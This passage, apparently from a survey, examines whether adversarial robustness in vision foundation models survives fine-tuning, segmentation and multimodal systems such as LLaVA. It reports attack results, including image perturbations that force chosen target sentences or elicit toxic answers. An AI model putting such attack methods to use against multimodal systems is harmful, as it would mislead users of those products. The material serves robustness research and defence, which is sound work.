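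*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found, by contrast, that linear probing gave the lowest robustness to shift, at 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, at 73%, across six kinds of training images, including photographs, infographics and quick drawings. Under the theory, linear probing is more robust only when the pretrained features already suit the task, which may not be true of infographics.

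### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, let fine-tuning do its damage and then partly undo it. Their method, WiSE-FT, takes the weights $\theta_0$ of the zero-shot model and the weights $\theta_1$ of the fine-tuned one, and averages them number by number:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

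They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift.

A model with two weights shows how averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights can help. Suppose the model multiplies a shape feature and a water feature by their weights, adds the results, and labels the image "kayak" if the sum is positive. The zero-shot weights are (2, 0). The training photographs all show kayaks on water, so fine-tuning changes the weights to (1, 3). The average is (1.5, 1.5).

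| Kayak photograph | Features (shape, water) | Zero-shot score | Fine-tuned score | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half hidden, on a lake | (−0.2, 1) | −0.4 (wrong) | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| On a car roof | (1, −0.6) | 2.0 | −0.8 (wrong) | 0.6 |

The averaged model gets both right because when one original model is wrong, the other is right by a larger margin. Wortsman and colleagues found a similar pattern in CLIP when they fine-tuned only the output layer. The zero-shot model had larger margins on shifted images, and the fine-tuned model had larger margins on ImageNet.

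These are their results, in per cent, for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. The last column is the average of the results on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

| Model | ImageNet | Five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Only the output layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

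WiSE-FT beat the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and the zero-shot model under shift. It requires no extra training, and the averaged model is no slower to run. Under shift, it also improved on fine-tuning by 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 points on wildlife images, even though the zero-shot model had under 30% accuracy on both.

Averaging the weights of two deep networks is not the same as averaging their scores, and if the networks were trained independently, the averaged network is usually no better than guessing. WiSE-FT works because fine-tuning normally keeps the weights close enough to their starting point that accuracy remains high all along the line between the original and fine-tuned weights. However, when *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on partly masked images, the halfway average was no longer near the best, perhaps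 because the weights had moved too far.

Vision models without a text encoder, such as the DINO family, have no zero-shot classifier to average with a fine-tuned model. For one such self-supervised model, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) instead averaged a linear-probed model with an LP-FT one.

### Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss

AdvFLYP, the adversarial method described earlier, adapts FLYP, a recipe from a 2022 paper by Goyal, Kumar and colleagues that is also titled *Finetune Like You Pretrain*. FLYP turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a dog" and continues training both of CLIP's encoders with the contrastive loss. It beat full fine-tuning by 4.2 points on shifted images, averaged over seven shifts, and by 1.8 points on the original distribution. With weight averaging added to both methods, it beat LP-FT by 1.3 points under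 shift.

It is unclear why the loss matters so much. Goyal and colleagues got worse results when they replaced the contrastive loss with an ordinary classification loss but kept the captions and still trained both encoders. A batch often contains several images of dogs, and the contrastive loss wrongly treats the caption of one as incorrect for the others, but correcting this flaw lowered accuracy.

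### Function-space regularisation

A penalty on changes to the weights is another way to keep a fine-tuned model close to the original, but equal changes in weights can have very different effects on the model's answers. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, penalise changes in the answers directly. For each training image x, they make a randomly altered copy x̃ as a stand-in for a shifted image, and minimise

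$$\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda_1\,\|f_\theta(\tilde x) - f_0(\tilde x)\|^2 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\tilde x)\big)$$

The second term keeps the fine-tuned model $f_\theta$ close to the original $f_0$ on the altered images. The third term, which resembles the consistency term in TRADES, keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions the same for both copies of an image. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy under distribution shift, in per cent.

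| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 / 59.4 | 63.3 / 49.8 | 59.8 / 43.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3 / 54.1 | 76.2 / 45.4 | 76.2 / 41.6 |
| FLYP | 82.3 / 56.3 | 76.4 / 46.5 | 76.1 / 41.1 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 75.5 / 62.4 | 77.6 / 47.5 | 64.4 / 42.4 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 83.3 / 63.0 | 79.0 / 52.2 | 76.9 / 46.3 |

Their method is the only one in the table that beats zero-shot CLIP under distribution shift with all three encoders. The weight penalty did nearly as well under shift with ViT-B/16, but its ImageNet accuracy was almost eight points lower.

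Some of the gain comes from the altered images rather than from staying close to CLIP. On ViT-B/32, the third term alone, which does not use the original model, raised accuracy under shift from 45.4% to 48.5%. The comparison also leaves out WiSE-FT, so it does not show whether the new method beats simple averaging.

### Copying attention does not copy robustness

An encoder's robustness might depend on which parts of an image it combines, or on the features it computes from them. A vision transformer's attention maps show which parts it combines by recording how much each patch draws on every other. To separate the two possibilities, Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, pretrained a small masked autoencoder, then trained new networks from random weights to classify images while copying the autoencoder's attention maps. For comparison, he fine-tuned the autoencoder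 itself.

The copied maps were almost perfect, about 97 times closer to the originals than the fine-tuned networks' maps were. Yet the fine-tuned networks were more robust, keeping between 1.8 and 5.8 percentage points more of their accuracy when conditions changed, depending on the random seed.

Ponnock then changed the attention directly, with a penalty that discouraged different patches from attending to the same places. The strongest penalty changed this overlap by half the difference between the copying and fine-tuned networks. At equal accuracy, average robustness changed by no more than 0.6 points. Three seeds were too few to rule out an effect of a few points, but there was no sign of a trend as the penalty grew.

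Most of the original gap came from stopping training too early. When the copying networks trained for the full 300 epochs, the gap shrank to between 0.1 and 1.1 points, although their attention barely changed. Robustness evidently depended on features that the networks were still learning. These experiments used small networks and 100 ImageNet classes, so the results may not hold for a large encoder. They suggest that developers should not judge from attention maps whether fine-tuning has preserved robustness.

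### Extrapolation and dataset bias

Even if fine-tuning preserved all the robustness gained in pretraining, the model would still be vulnerable to some shifts. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) compared 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet with 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on sketches, but none had more than 1.8 points on ImageNetV2, even though the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion image–text pairs.

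They explain the difference with a single-layer classifier. If the training images cover only some directions W, gradient descent from starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$ ends at

$$\hat w = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the downstream data. The second is the part of the starting weights that lies outside W, which fine-tuning never changes. Pretraining can therefore affect the model's answers only for images that differ from the downstream data in a direction outside W. A single-layer model has no features for fine-tuning to distort, so this limit on what pretraining can offer applies even when fine-tuning does no damage.

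Suppose 90% of the cats in a fine-tuning set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. The model learns from this data to rely on the background. Pretraining does not correct this reliance when the test set reverses the proportions, even though every test image still resembles something in the fine-tuning set. Pretraining can help if the fine-tuning photographs were taken by day and the test photographs at night, because the encoder has already been trained on night images.

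Experiments with altered ImageNet images gave consistent results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pretrained models had a lot of effective robustness when a colour tint appeared only in testing, but almost none when each class had a typical tint in training that was no longer linked to the class in testing.

Biased data therefore needs a separate remedy, but a small dataset can be enough if the encoder is good. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so models learn to use gender to predict hair colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built a set of 64 pictures of women, pairing each real photograph with a copy edited to show the other hair colour. CLIP was more robust when fine-tuned on these 64 pictures than on all of CelebA, and it also worked on men.

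### Small datasets and the cost in task accuracy

The remedies are much less reliable when there is little downstream data. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on one shifted version of ImageNet at a time and tested them on the others. The table shows the resulting changes, in percentage points, for two base-size transformers, one pretrained on ImageNet-21K and the other on LAION-2B's 2 billion image–text pairs. Before this fine-tuning, they averaged 57.8% and 61.5%, respectively, on the shifted sets.

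| Method | ImageNet-21K | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −5.5 | −38.1 |
| LP-FT | −2.6 | −37.1 |
| WiSE-FT | +1.7 | −21.6 |
| LoRA | −2.1 | −3.6 |
| Linear probing | −0.3 | −2.0 |

The model with the broader pretraining was more robust than the other before fine-tuning but far less robust afterward. Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning (LP-FT) hardly helped, and weight averaging recovered less than half of the lost robustness.

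Much of this collapse came from the training settings. With a different optimiser and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1. It was still one of the two least robust models of its size, so the warning about small datasets still applies. But the largest losses are avoidable. SigLIP 2 lost 25.7 points with full fine-tuning and only 3.1 when Hwang and colleagues penalised changes to the weights that mattered most to the original model.

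A developer fine-tuning CLIP on a dataset as large as ImageNet can use WiSE-FT to avoid losing robustness without giving up task accuracy, since the method improved accuracy on both the original and the shifted images. With a small dataset, freezing the encoder is the safest choice, but accuracy on the task may drop. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on the original distribution, linear probing, which freezes the encoder, was 2.2 points less accurate than full fine-tuning on average and 7.4 points less accurate on satellite images.

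A developer cannot tell from task accuracy alone whether fine-tuning has preserved robustness. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with two learning rates, and the resulting models differed by 0.3 points in accuracy on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under changed conditions. To choose well between such settings, a developer needs some test images from the changed conditions.

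## Whether robustness carries over to segmentation, depth estimation and multimodal models

Nearly all tests of inherited robustness so far have used classification, in which the attacker has to change one answer per image. Developers also use vision foundation models to label pixels, estimate distances and supply language models with images. Most of these systems use the embeddings of individual patches, while adversarial training often acts directly only on the embedding of the whole image.

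### Segmentation and depth estimation

Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, made a DINO encoder robust after pretraining and tested it on three kinds of task. They used DeACL, a method similar to FARE. It trains a new encoder $f_R$ on clean images x and attacked images x′ by minimising

$$d\big(f_R(x), f(x)\big) + 2\,d\big(f_R(x'), f_R(x)\big)$$

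where f is the original encoder and d measures how far two embeddings differ in direction. The first term preserves the original embeddings of clean images, and the second keeps attacked images close to clean ones. The team then froze the encoder and trained a linear output layer for each dataset.

They ran two kinds of attack at 8/255. An embedding attack moves the embedding as far as possible from its original position without using the task. A task attack also uses the output layer and raises the task loss. The table lists the ordinary encoder's result first and the DeACL encoder's second. Classification is measured by accuracy in per cent, segmentation by mean intersection over union, and depth by error in metres, so lower is better for depth.

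| Task and dataset | Clean | Embedding attack | Task attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CIFAR-10 | 94 / 91 | 1 / 73 | 0 / 2 |
| Classification, STL10 | 98 / 97 | 0 / 83 | 0 / 23 |
| Segmentation, ADE20K | 27 / 24 | 1 / 14 | 1 / 1 |
| Segmentation, Cityscapes | 45 / 36 | 6 / 31 | 6 / 3 |
| Segmentation, PASCAL VOC | 56 / 51 | 6 / 30 | 0 / 2 |
| Depth, NYU-Depth v2 | 0.61 / 0.68 | 1.28 / 0.92 | 1.79 / 1.71 |

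In tests by Kowalczuk and colleagues, clean performance fell on every dataset, most of all on the street scenes of Cityscapes. DeACL made the embedding attack much less harmful, but the task attacks were about as damaging as before. These results are milder than their conclusion that methods tested only on classification significantly degrade both clean and robust performance on other tasks.

The task attack also succeeded on CIFAR-10, where the DeACL encoder kept only 2% accuracy. So these results do not show that robustness disappears between classification and segmentation, because the encoder had hardly any robustness in classification except on STL10. STL10's images come from ImageNet, the dataset the team used for DeACL.

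The same encoder got 73% accuracy under the embedding attack and 2% under the task attack because the embedding attack maximizes how far the embedding moves, which may not be what does the most harm. Suppose an attacker can move an embedding by 5 in one direction or by 1 in another, and the boundary with the next class is 0.8 away in the second direction. The embedding attack moves it by 5 and leaves the answer unchanged, while the task attack moves it by 1, which is enough to cross the boundary. High accuracy under an embedding attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The theory of frozen encoders gives a guarantee only if the longest possible move is short.

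No one seems to have published a test of AdvXL or ΔCLIP on segmentation or depth estimation, although the AdvXL weights are public. Testing these encoders would be much more informative than testing DeACL, because they do withstand strong attacks on classification.

### One altered image can disrupt many tasks

An embedding attack does substantial harm to an ordinary encoder, and the attacker does not need to know how a product uses the embeddings. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) compared such attacks with task attacks on a small frozen DINOv2 encoder. The attacks typically changed each pixel value by about 1% of the brightness range. These are the scores on PASCAL VOC photographs.

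| What the attacker targets | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Classification output | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Segmentation output | 40.6 | 9.2 |
| Patch embeddings | 0.1 | 11.6 |

The attack on the patch embeddings did nearly as much damage to each task as the attack designed for that task. By contrast, the attack on the segmentation output left the classification score at 40.6%. Ordinary image edits did little harm to the same system. Heavy JPEG compression, for example, lowered its score on each task by less than a point.

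The attacks also degraded other uses of the embeddings. In retrieving photographs of the same building, DINOv2's average precision on the easy cases fell from 82.1% to 0.6% for the small model and from 85.2% to 7.4% for the largest. Pulfer and colleagues also attacked PaliGemma, a Google model that answers questions about images, through its SigLIP encoder without running its language model. Its caption score fell from 131.4 to 16.4.

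*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) presents another task-agnostic attack, designed for encoders that use attention. Lei and colleagues trace task-agnostic attacks on pretrained encoders back to at least 2022.

Fine-tuning offers some protection if the attacker has only the public weights. Pulfer and colleagues adapted three encoders to ImageNet and attacked them with adversarial images computed on the original encoders. Accuracy under attack was between 84.5% and 92.4% after full fine-tuning, but between 10.4% and 15.6% after LoRA. An encoder adapted with LoRA evidently stays similar enough to the original for the attack to transfer, yet LoRA on clean images usually destroys inherited robustness. Full fine-tuning does not protect against an attacker who obtains the new weights.

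The attacks rarely transferred between encoder families, and Pulfer and colleagues note that resizing or flipping an altered image can undo their effect.

### How LLaVA joins an image encoder to a language model

LLaVA, into which Schlarmann and colleagues inserted the FARE encoder, is the usual test case for multimodal systems. In version 1.5, the CLIP encoder divides a 336 by 336 pixel image into 576 patches and produces an embedding for each. A small projection network converts each embedding into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The language model receives these vectors and the user's question, then writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

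Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, describe the two stages of its training. The first trains only the projection, on image–text pairs. The second, called instruction tuning, trains the projection and the language model on questions and answers about images. The encoder normally stays frozen throughout. Both stages minimise

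$$L = -\sum_t \log P\big(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\, x,\, p\big)$$

where x is the image, p the question and $y_t$ the token at position t of the correct answer. An untargeted attack changes the image within the budget to raise L. A targeted attack replaces the correct answer with a sentence of the attacker's choice and lowers L.

High accuracy on clean images does not guarantee robustness to adversarial attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision with PGD attacks. Llama answered fewer questions correctly than LLaVA on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack.

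### ΔLLaVA

Wang and colleagues built ΔLLaVA by putting ΔCLIP, their adversarially pretrained encoder, into LLaVA and then training the model as usual. They also built Δ²LLaVA, which adds adversarial training during the second stage, in one version at 4/255 and another at 8/255. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions of COCO photographs and percentage accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about images. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people, and it can exceed 100.

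| Model | Captions: clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | Questions: clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 94.0 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 61.8 | 31.3 | 22.4 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| Δ²LLaVA, trained at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
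| Δ²LLaVA, trained at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

Changing the encoder gave most of the benefit. At 4/255, ΔLLaVA lost about a sixth of its caption score, LLaVA with FARE lost half, and LLaVA with ordinary CLIP lost nearly all of it. Adversarially training the whole system added a few more points on captions. Its largest gain was on questions at 8/255, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to 52.4%, but accuracy on clean questions fell by more than five points.

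This is strong evidence that built-in robustness can survive a change of task, because ΔCLIP was trained to match images with captions, and the language model that uses its embeddings was not trained on attacked images. The result also suggests that the patch embeddings are fairly stable. That is encouraging for segmentation, although describing a street scene needs much less precision than outlining every object in it.

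ΔLLaVA also remained good at fine detail in clean images. On TextVQA, which asks questions about text in photographs, it scored 45.1%, compared with 46.1% for LLaVA with ordinary CLIP at the same image size and 27.1% for LLaVA with FARE.

As in the zero-shot comparison, though, ΔCLIP and FARE also differ in size, resolution and training data.

### A test that predicts which encoders will transfer

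Malik and colleagues removed the differences in size and resolution. They also tried to predict which robust encoders would suit LLaVA before spending the compute to train it. Their test trains a single linear layer W that maps the embeddings of a robust encoder $\phi_r$ onto those of CLIP's encoder $\phi_c$:

$$\min_W\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[1 - \cos\big(\phi_c(x),\, W\phi_r(x)\big)\Big]$$

Comparing the mapped embeddings with CLIP's embeddings of class names then turns the robust encoder into a zero-shot classifier. The last step is to attack this classifier at 1/255 on several datasets.

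The test makes sense because LLaVA's first stage similarly fits a small projection to a frozen encoder. It should show whether the encoder has the information needed for language, and whether that information is robust. Suppose CLIP places two kinds of bird 1 apart and the robust encoder places them 0.1 apart. W then has to multiply that difference by ten, which also multiplies any shift an attacker causes in the same direction by ten.

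The huge and giant AdvXL encoders did well. Both were adversarially pretrained on captioned web images, then adversarially trained on ImageNet. Encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone did clearly worse.

The test's predictions were correct when Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA with some of these encoders, but the evidence is limited. They used only three models in both the test and LLaVA training, the two AdvXL models and an ImageNet-only base-size vision transformer. The ImageNet-only model was also much smaller, so a rule of choosing the largest robust encoder would have predicted the same order. The test is still attractive as a first check because it takes little compute.

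### Encoders of matched size

For the main comparison, Malik and colleagues used a large AdvXL encoder that had gone through the web-scale adversarial pretraining but not the ImageNet stage. It has the same architecture as the large CLIP encoder, and they retrained FARE at 336 by 336 pixels to match.

Their strongest attack at 8/255 uses several correct captions or answers for each image, then repeats the attack at higher numerical precision on the images where it failed. The next table averages results over two captioning datasets and four question sets, with 500 images from each.

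| Encoder | Adversarial training | Captions: clean | Attacked | Questions: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large | none | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE, large | ImageNet, after ordinary pretraining | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Vision transformer, base | ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL, huge | web pairs, then ImageNet | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| AdvXL, giant | web pairs, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
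| AdvXL, large | web pairs only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

At equal model size, the web-trained encoder scored 41.6 on captioning under attack, compared with 13.0 for FARE, so size and resolution cannot explain most of ΔCLIP's advantage either. The web-trained encoder also had better clean scores than FARE. The ordering was the same in OpenFlamingo, which uses a different language model and connects the encoder to it differently.

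In a second set of experiments, Malik and colleagues fully fine-tuned the language model with each encoder. FARE still scored 18.0 on COCO captions under the strongest attack, compared with 43.9 for the huge AdvXL model. This suggests that FARE's weaker results are not explained by its having to imitate CLIP's embeddings for a language model that never adapts to it.

The ImageNet training stage made AdvXL less useful in LLaVA. The clearest evidence comes from the huge encoder, which Malik and colleagues tested with and without this stage. The average caption score under attack was 44.2 without the stage and 32.9 with it. Accuracy on clean TextVQA questions was 42.3% without it and 21.0% with it. Classifying ImageNet pictures rarely requires reading, so an encoder can lose the ability to read text without its training loss rising. TeCoA, which also trains on ImageNet classes, did badly on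 TextVQA too.

Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial pretraining needs captions as well as images, and that scaling up on images alone is not enough. Their experiments don't establish the second claim, because their only encoder without captions was the base-size model trained on ImageNet, so both the model and its dataset were small. An encoder trained adversarially on a billion images without captions, perhaps with a DINO loss, might transfer well. The matched comparison also doesn't show whether adversarial training has to start early, because the two encoders' training data still differ.

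The web-trained encoder was less robust than ordinary CLIP to some image corruptions. As fog went from its mildest to its heaviest setting, the COCO caption score fell by 61% with the web-trained encoder and by 14% with CLIP. For reduced contrast, the drops were 95% and 31%. The web-trained encoder did better under JPEG compression, with a drop of 3% compared with 11% for CLIP. An adversarially trained encoder may have learned to ignore faint differences, which would help against small perturbations but hurt when fog makes the whole scene faint.

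### The weakest encoder sets the limit

Some multimodal systems feed two encoders into one language model. Malik and colleagues found that pairing an ordinary encoder with a robust one does little to protect the system. On COCO captions under attack at 4/255, LLaVA scored 93.2 with the giant AdvXL encoder, 12.4 with CLIP and 18.1 with both. On clean images, the combined system matched CLIP's score of 125.9.

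This is probably because the language model was trained on clean images, where CLIP's embeddings are the more informative of the two. It therefore learned to rely on them, and its training didn't prepare it for images where they are wrong.

Attacks also transferred mainly between similar encoders. Malik and colleagues created attack images using LLaVA with a CLIP encoder. These images left the caption score almost unchanged when the encoder was AdvXL, even though the language model was the same, so most of the vulnerability evidently lies in the encoder. On COCO, the embeddings of clean and attacked images had a cosine similarity of about 0.53 with CLIP and 0.95 with the adversarially trained AdvXL.

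Adding random noise to attacked images raised CLIP's figure to 0.71, recovering much of the lost performance. The defence still worked against an attacker who knew about the noise and averaged over it, but Malik and colleagues say it does not hold against fully adaptive white-box attackers.

### Adversarial training of the whole system

Adversarial training of the language model does harm if the encoder remains ordinary. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on attacked images with an ordinary CLIP encoder, its caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its accuracy on questions about clean images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under the strongest attack, it scored zero on both captioning and question answering, which is consistent with most of the vulnerability lying in the encoder.

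When the encoder is frozen, the failure is easy to understand, because the attacker can move the embeddings almost anywhere. The language model then has to produce the right caption from vectors that no longer describe the picture, and the best it can do is rely less on the image and guess. The same training from ordinary CLIP also failed for Wang and colleagues, who let the encoder change, and the reason is less clear. Gradually increasing the attack budget, as Ngnawé and colleagues did to rescue their classifiers, might help in their setting.

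The same training also improved robustness when it started from the large web-trained encoder. Under the strongest attack, the caption score rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy on questions rose from 25.9% to 30.2%. Without an attack, the caption score fell to 92.1 and accuracy on questions fell to 49.4%. Using adversarial training in both of LLaVA's stages instead of just the second did not improve the caption score, and it raised accuracy on questions by half a point.

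During this training, Wang and colleagues updated the encoder at a twentieth of the base learning rate, while Malik and colleagues normally kept it frozen. When Malik and colleagues updated it too, the average caption score fell only slightly at 4/255, from 81.2 to 79.4, but it fell more at 8/255, from 65.3 to 59.3, and under the strongest attack, from 43.5 to 35.1.

These results may be compatible. Δ²LLaVA was more robust than ΔLLaVA, but Wang and colleagues did not compare it to a version with a frozen encoder, which might have done even better. A low learning rate may also limit the damage that adversarial training does to the encoder. For now, freezing a robust encoder is the safer choice, because adversarial training on the smaller instruction data can evidently weaken what the encoder learned from billions of image–caption samples, as adversarial training on ImageNet did.

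### Targeted attacks and harmful output

Wang and colleagues repeated Schlarmann and colleagues' test with six target sentences and ten images for each. At a budget of 4/255, the attack again always worked with ordinary CLIP and never with a robust encoder. At 16/255, it worked in 65% of trials with FARE, 27% with TeCoA and 3% with the version of Δ²LLaVA trained at 8/255. ΔLLaVA, which has only the robust encoder, was also more vulnerable than Δ²LLaVA at 16/255.

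A model can avoid the attacker's target sentence and still describe the image wrongly, so a failed attack does not always mean that the model is still useful. Under the 4/255 attacks, ΔLLaVA's caption score was 121.1, compared with 80.4 for FARE and 65.2 for TeCoA.

Wang and colleagues' attack on FARE at 8/255 succeeded in fewer than 2% of trials, while Malik and colleagues report that most of theirs succeeded. Malik and colleagues ran twice as many attack steps, used larger images and chose partly different sentences, any of which could have contributed to the difference. Their own systems withstood the attacks.

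Malik and colleagues also tested whether altered images could provoke toxic text. They paired each image with about 1,200 prompts written to elicit harmful responses and counted the toxic answers. At 16/255, there were 573 with ordinary CLIP, 274 with FARE, 217 with the web-trained encoder and 196 after adversarial training of the whole system. At 128/255, a clearly visible change, there were more toxic answers with FARE (626) than with ordinary CLIP (541), compared with 271 with the web-trained encoder and 261 after adversarial training of the whole system.

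None of these systems had been trained specifically against such attacks, so the reduction is a useful side effect of a robust encoder. But the prompts alone can elicit toxic answers, so some of those that remain probably have little to do with the image, and a more robust encoder cannot prevent them.

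## What built-in robustness costs and which attacks it leaves open

Adversarial pretraining takes more compute than ordinary pretraining because every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Each step changes the image, and the next step needs a new gradient for the changed image, so the steps cannot run in parallel.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure this cost in units of one forward pass. An ordinary training step takes about three units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. An attack step takes only two, because its backward pass doesn't compute gradients for the weights. By this count, training with k attack steps costs

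$$\frac{2k+3}{3}$$

times as much as ordinary training. The TRADES loss adds four units, because it also needs the model's output on the clean images.

| Attack steps | Plain adversarial training | With TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 times | 3.0 times |
| 3 | 3.0 times | 4.3 times |
| 10 | 7.7 times | 9.0 times |

AdvXL reduced training compute by using one-step attacks on small images for most of the run. After training, a robust encoder takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one of the same size.

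### Must a robust model be less accurate?

Robust models usually do somewhat worse on clean images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that this is unavoidable for some tasks. In the paper's example, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, and d weak features are each drawn from a normal distribution with small mean ηy and variance 1.

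The average of 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the mean to −0.03y, making the sign almost always wrong, while barely affecting the strong feature.

If the strong feature is right with probability p, the theorem limits any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ to

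$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

If the strong feature is right 95% of the time (p = 0.95), a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. The attack makes the weak features look like those of the other class. When the strong feature is right, the attacked example therefore looks just like a clean example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such examples make up 5% of clean data, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong. This means it predicts the class indicated by the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. Under attack, that prediction is correct in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right, so accuracy is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

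More data cannot remove this limit, because it comes from the task itself. But the proof assumes that no classifier is both very accurate and robust, which may not be true of photographs. People recognise most objects in photographs and are hard to fool with small changes. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks can beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore.

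Experiments give mixed evidence on whether adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that it could improve clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on handwritten digits, but lowered it on the full datasets. The gap between robust and ordinary training seems to shrink at much larger scale. AdvXL's clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 73.0% to 83.3% as its models and data grew, and ΔCLIP came within two points of ordinary CLIP, though it was still 24 points behind on satellite images. The gap may shrink because ordinary training gets most of its benefit from a moderate dataset, while robust training keeps benefiting from much more data.

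Higher accuracy does not by itself make a model robust. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and fitted a curve relating their accuracy to the size of the ℓ∞ change needed to fool them. On that curve, the change needed to fool a model with 80% accuracy is about two thirds smaller than for a model with 60% accuracy.

### The predicted ceiling on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far scale alone could take adversarial training. They trained convolutional networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, with a ten-step attack at 8/255. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For generated images as good as real ones, it is

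$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A second fit converts the loss into robust accuracy, as 1.2575 − 0.7496L. However large N and D become, the loss stays above 0.48, so robust accuracy cannot exceed about 90%.

Progress towards that ceiling is slow. With 316 million parameters and 100 million images, the formulas give a loss of 0.684 and a robust accuracy of about 74.5%. Increasing both tenfold takes 100 times the compute and raises robust accuracy only to about 81%. Flaws in the generated images lower the ceiling, to about 84% for the best image generator in the study. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

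The formula was still useful for planning. It suggested that the previous record holder was too large for its training set, and a network less than a third of its size scored about one point higher with the same compute. The best network in the study reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy.

That network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label those images, and the team judged 727 of them invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had created what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

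Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. A perfect score is the wrong target for this test because it would require a model to give some images labels that no longer fit them. Excluding these invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

The human score is strikingly close to the predicted ceiling, but this could be partly luck. The ceiling is about 16 points above any result in the study, and only three people took part. CIFAR-10 images are also tiny, so an attack at 8/255 may change an animal's appearance more easily than an attack at 4/255 on a full-size photograph.

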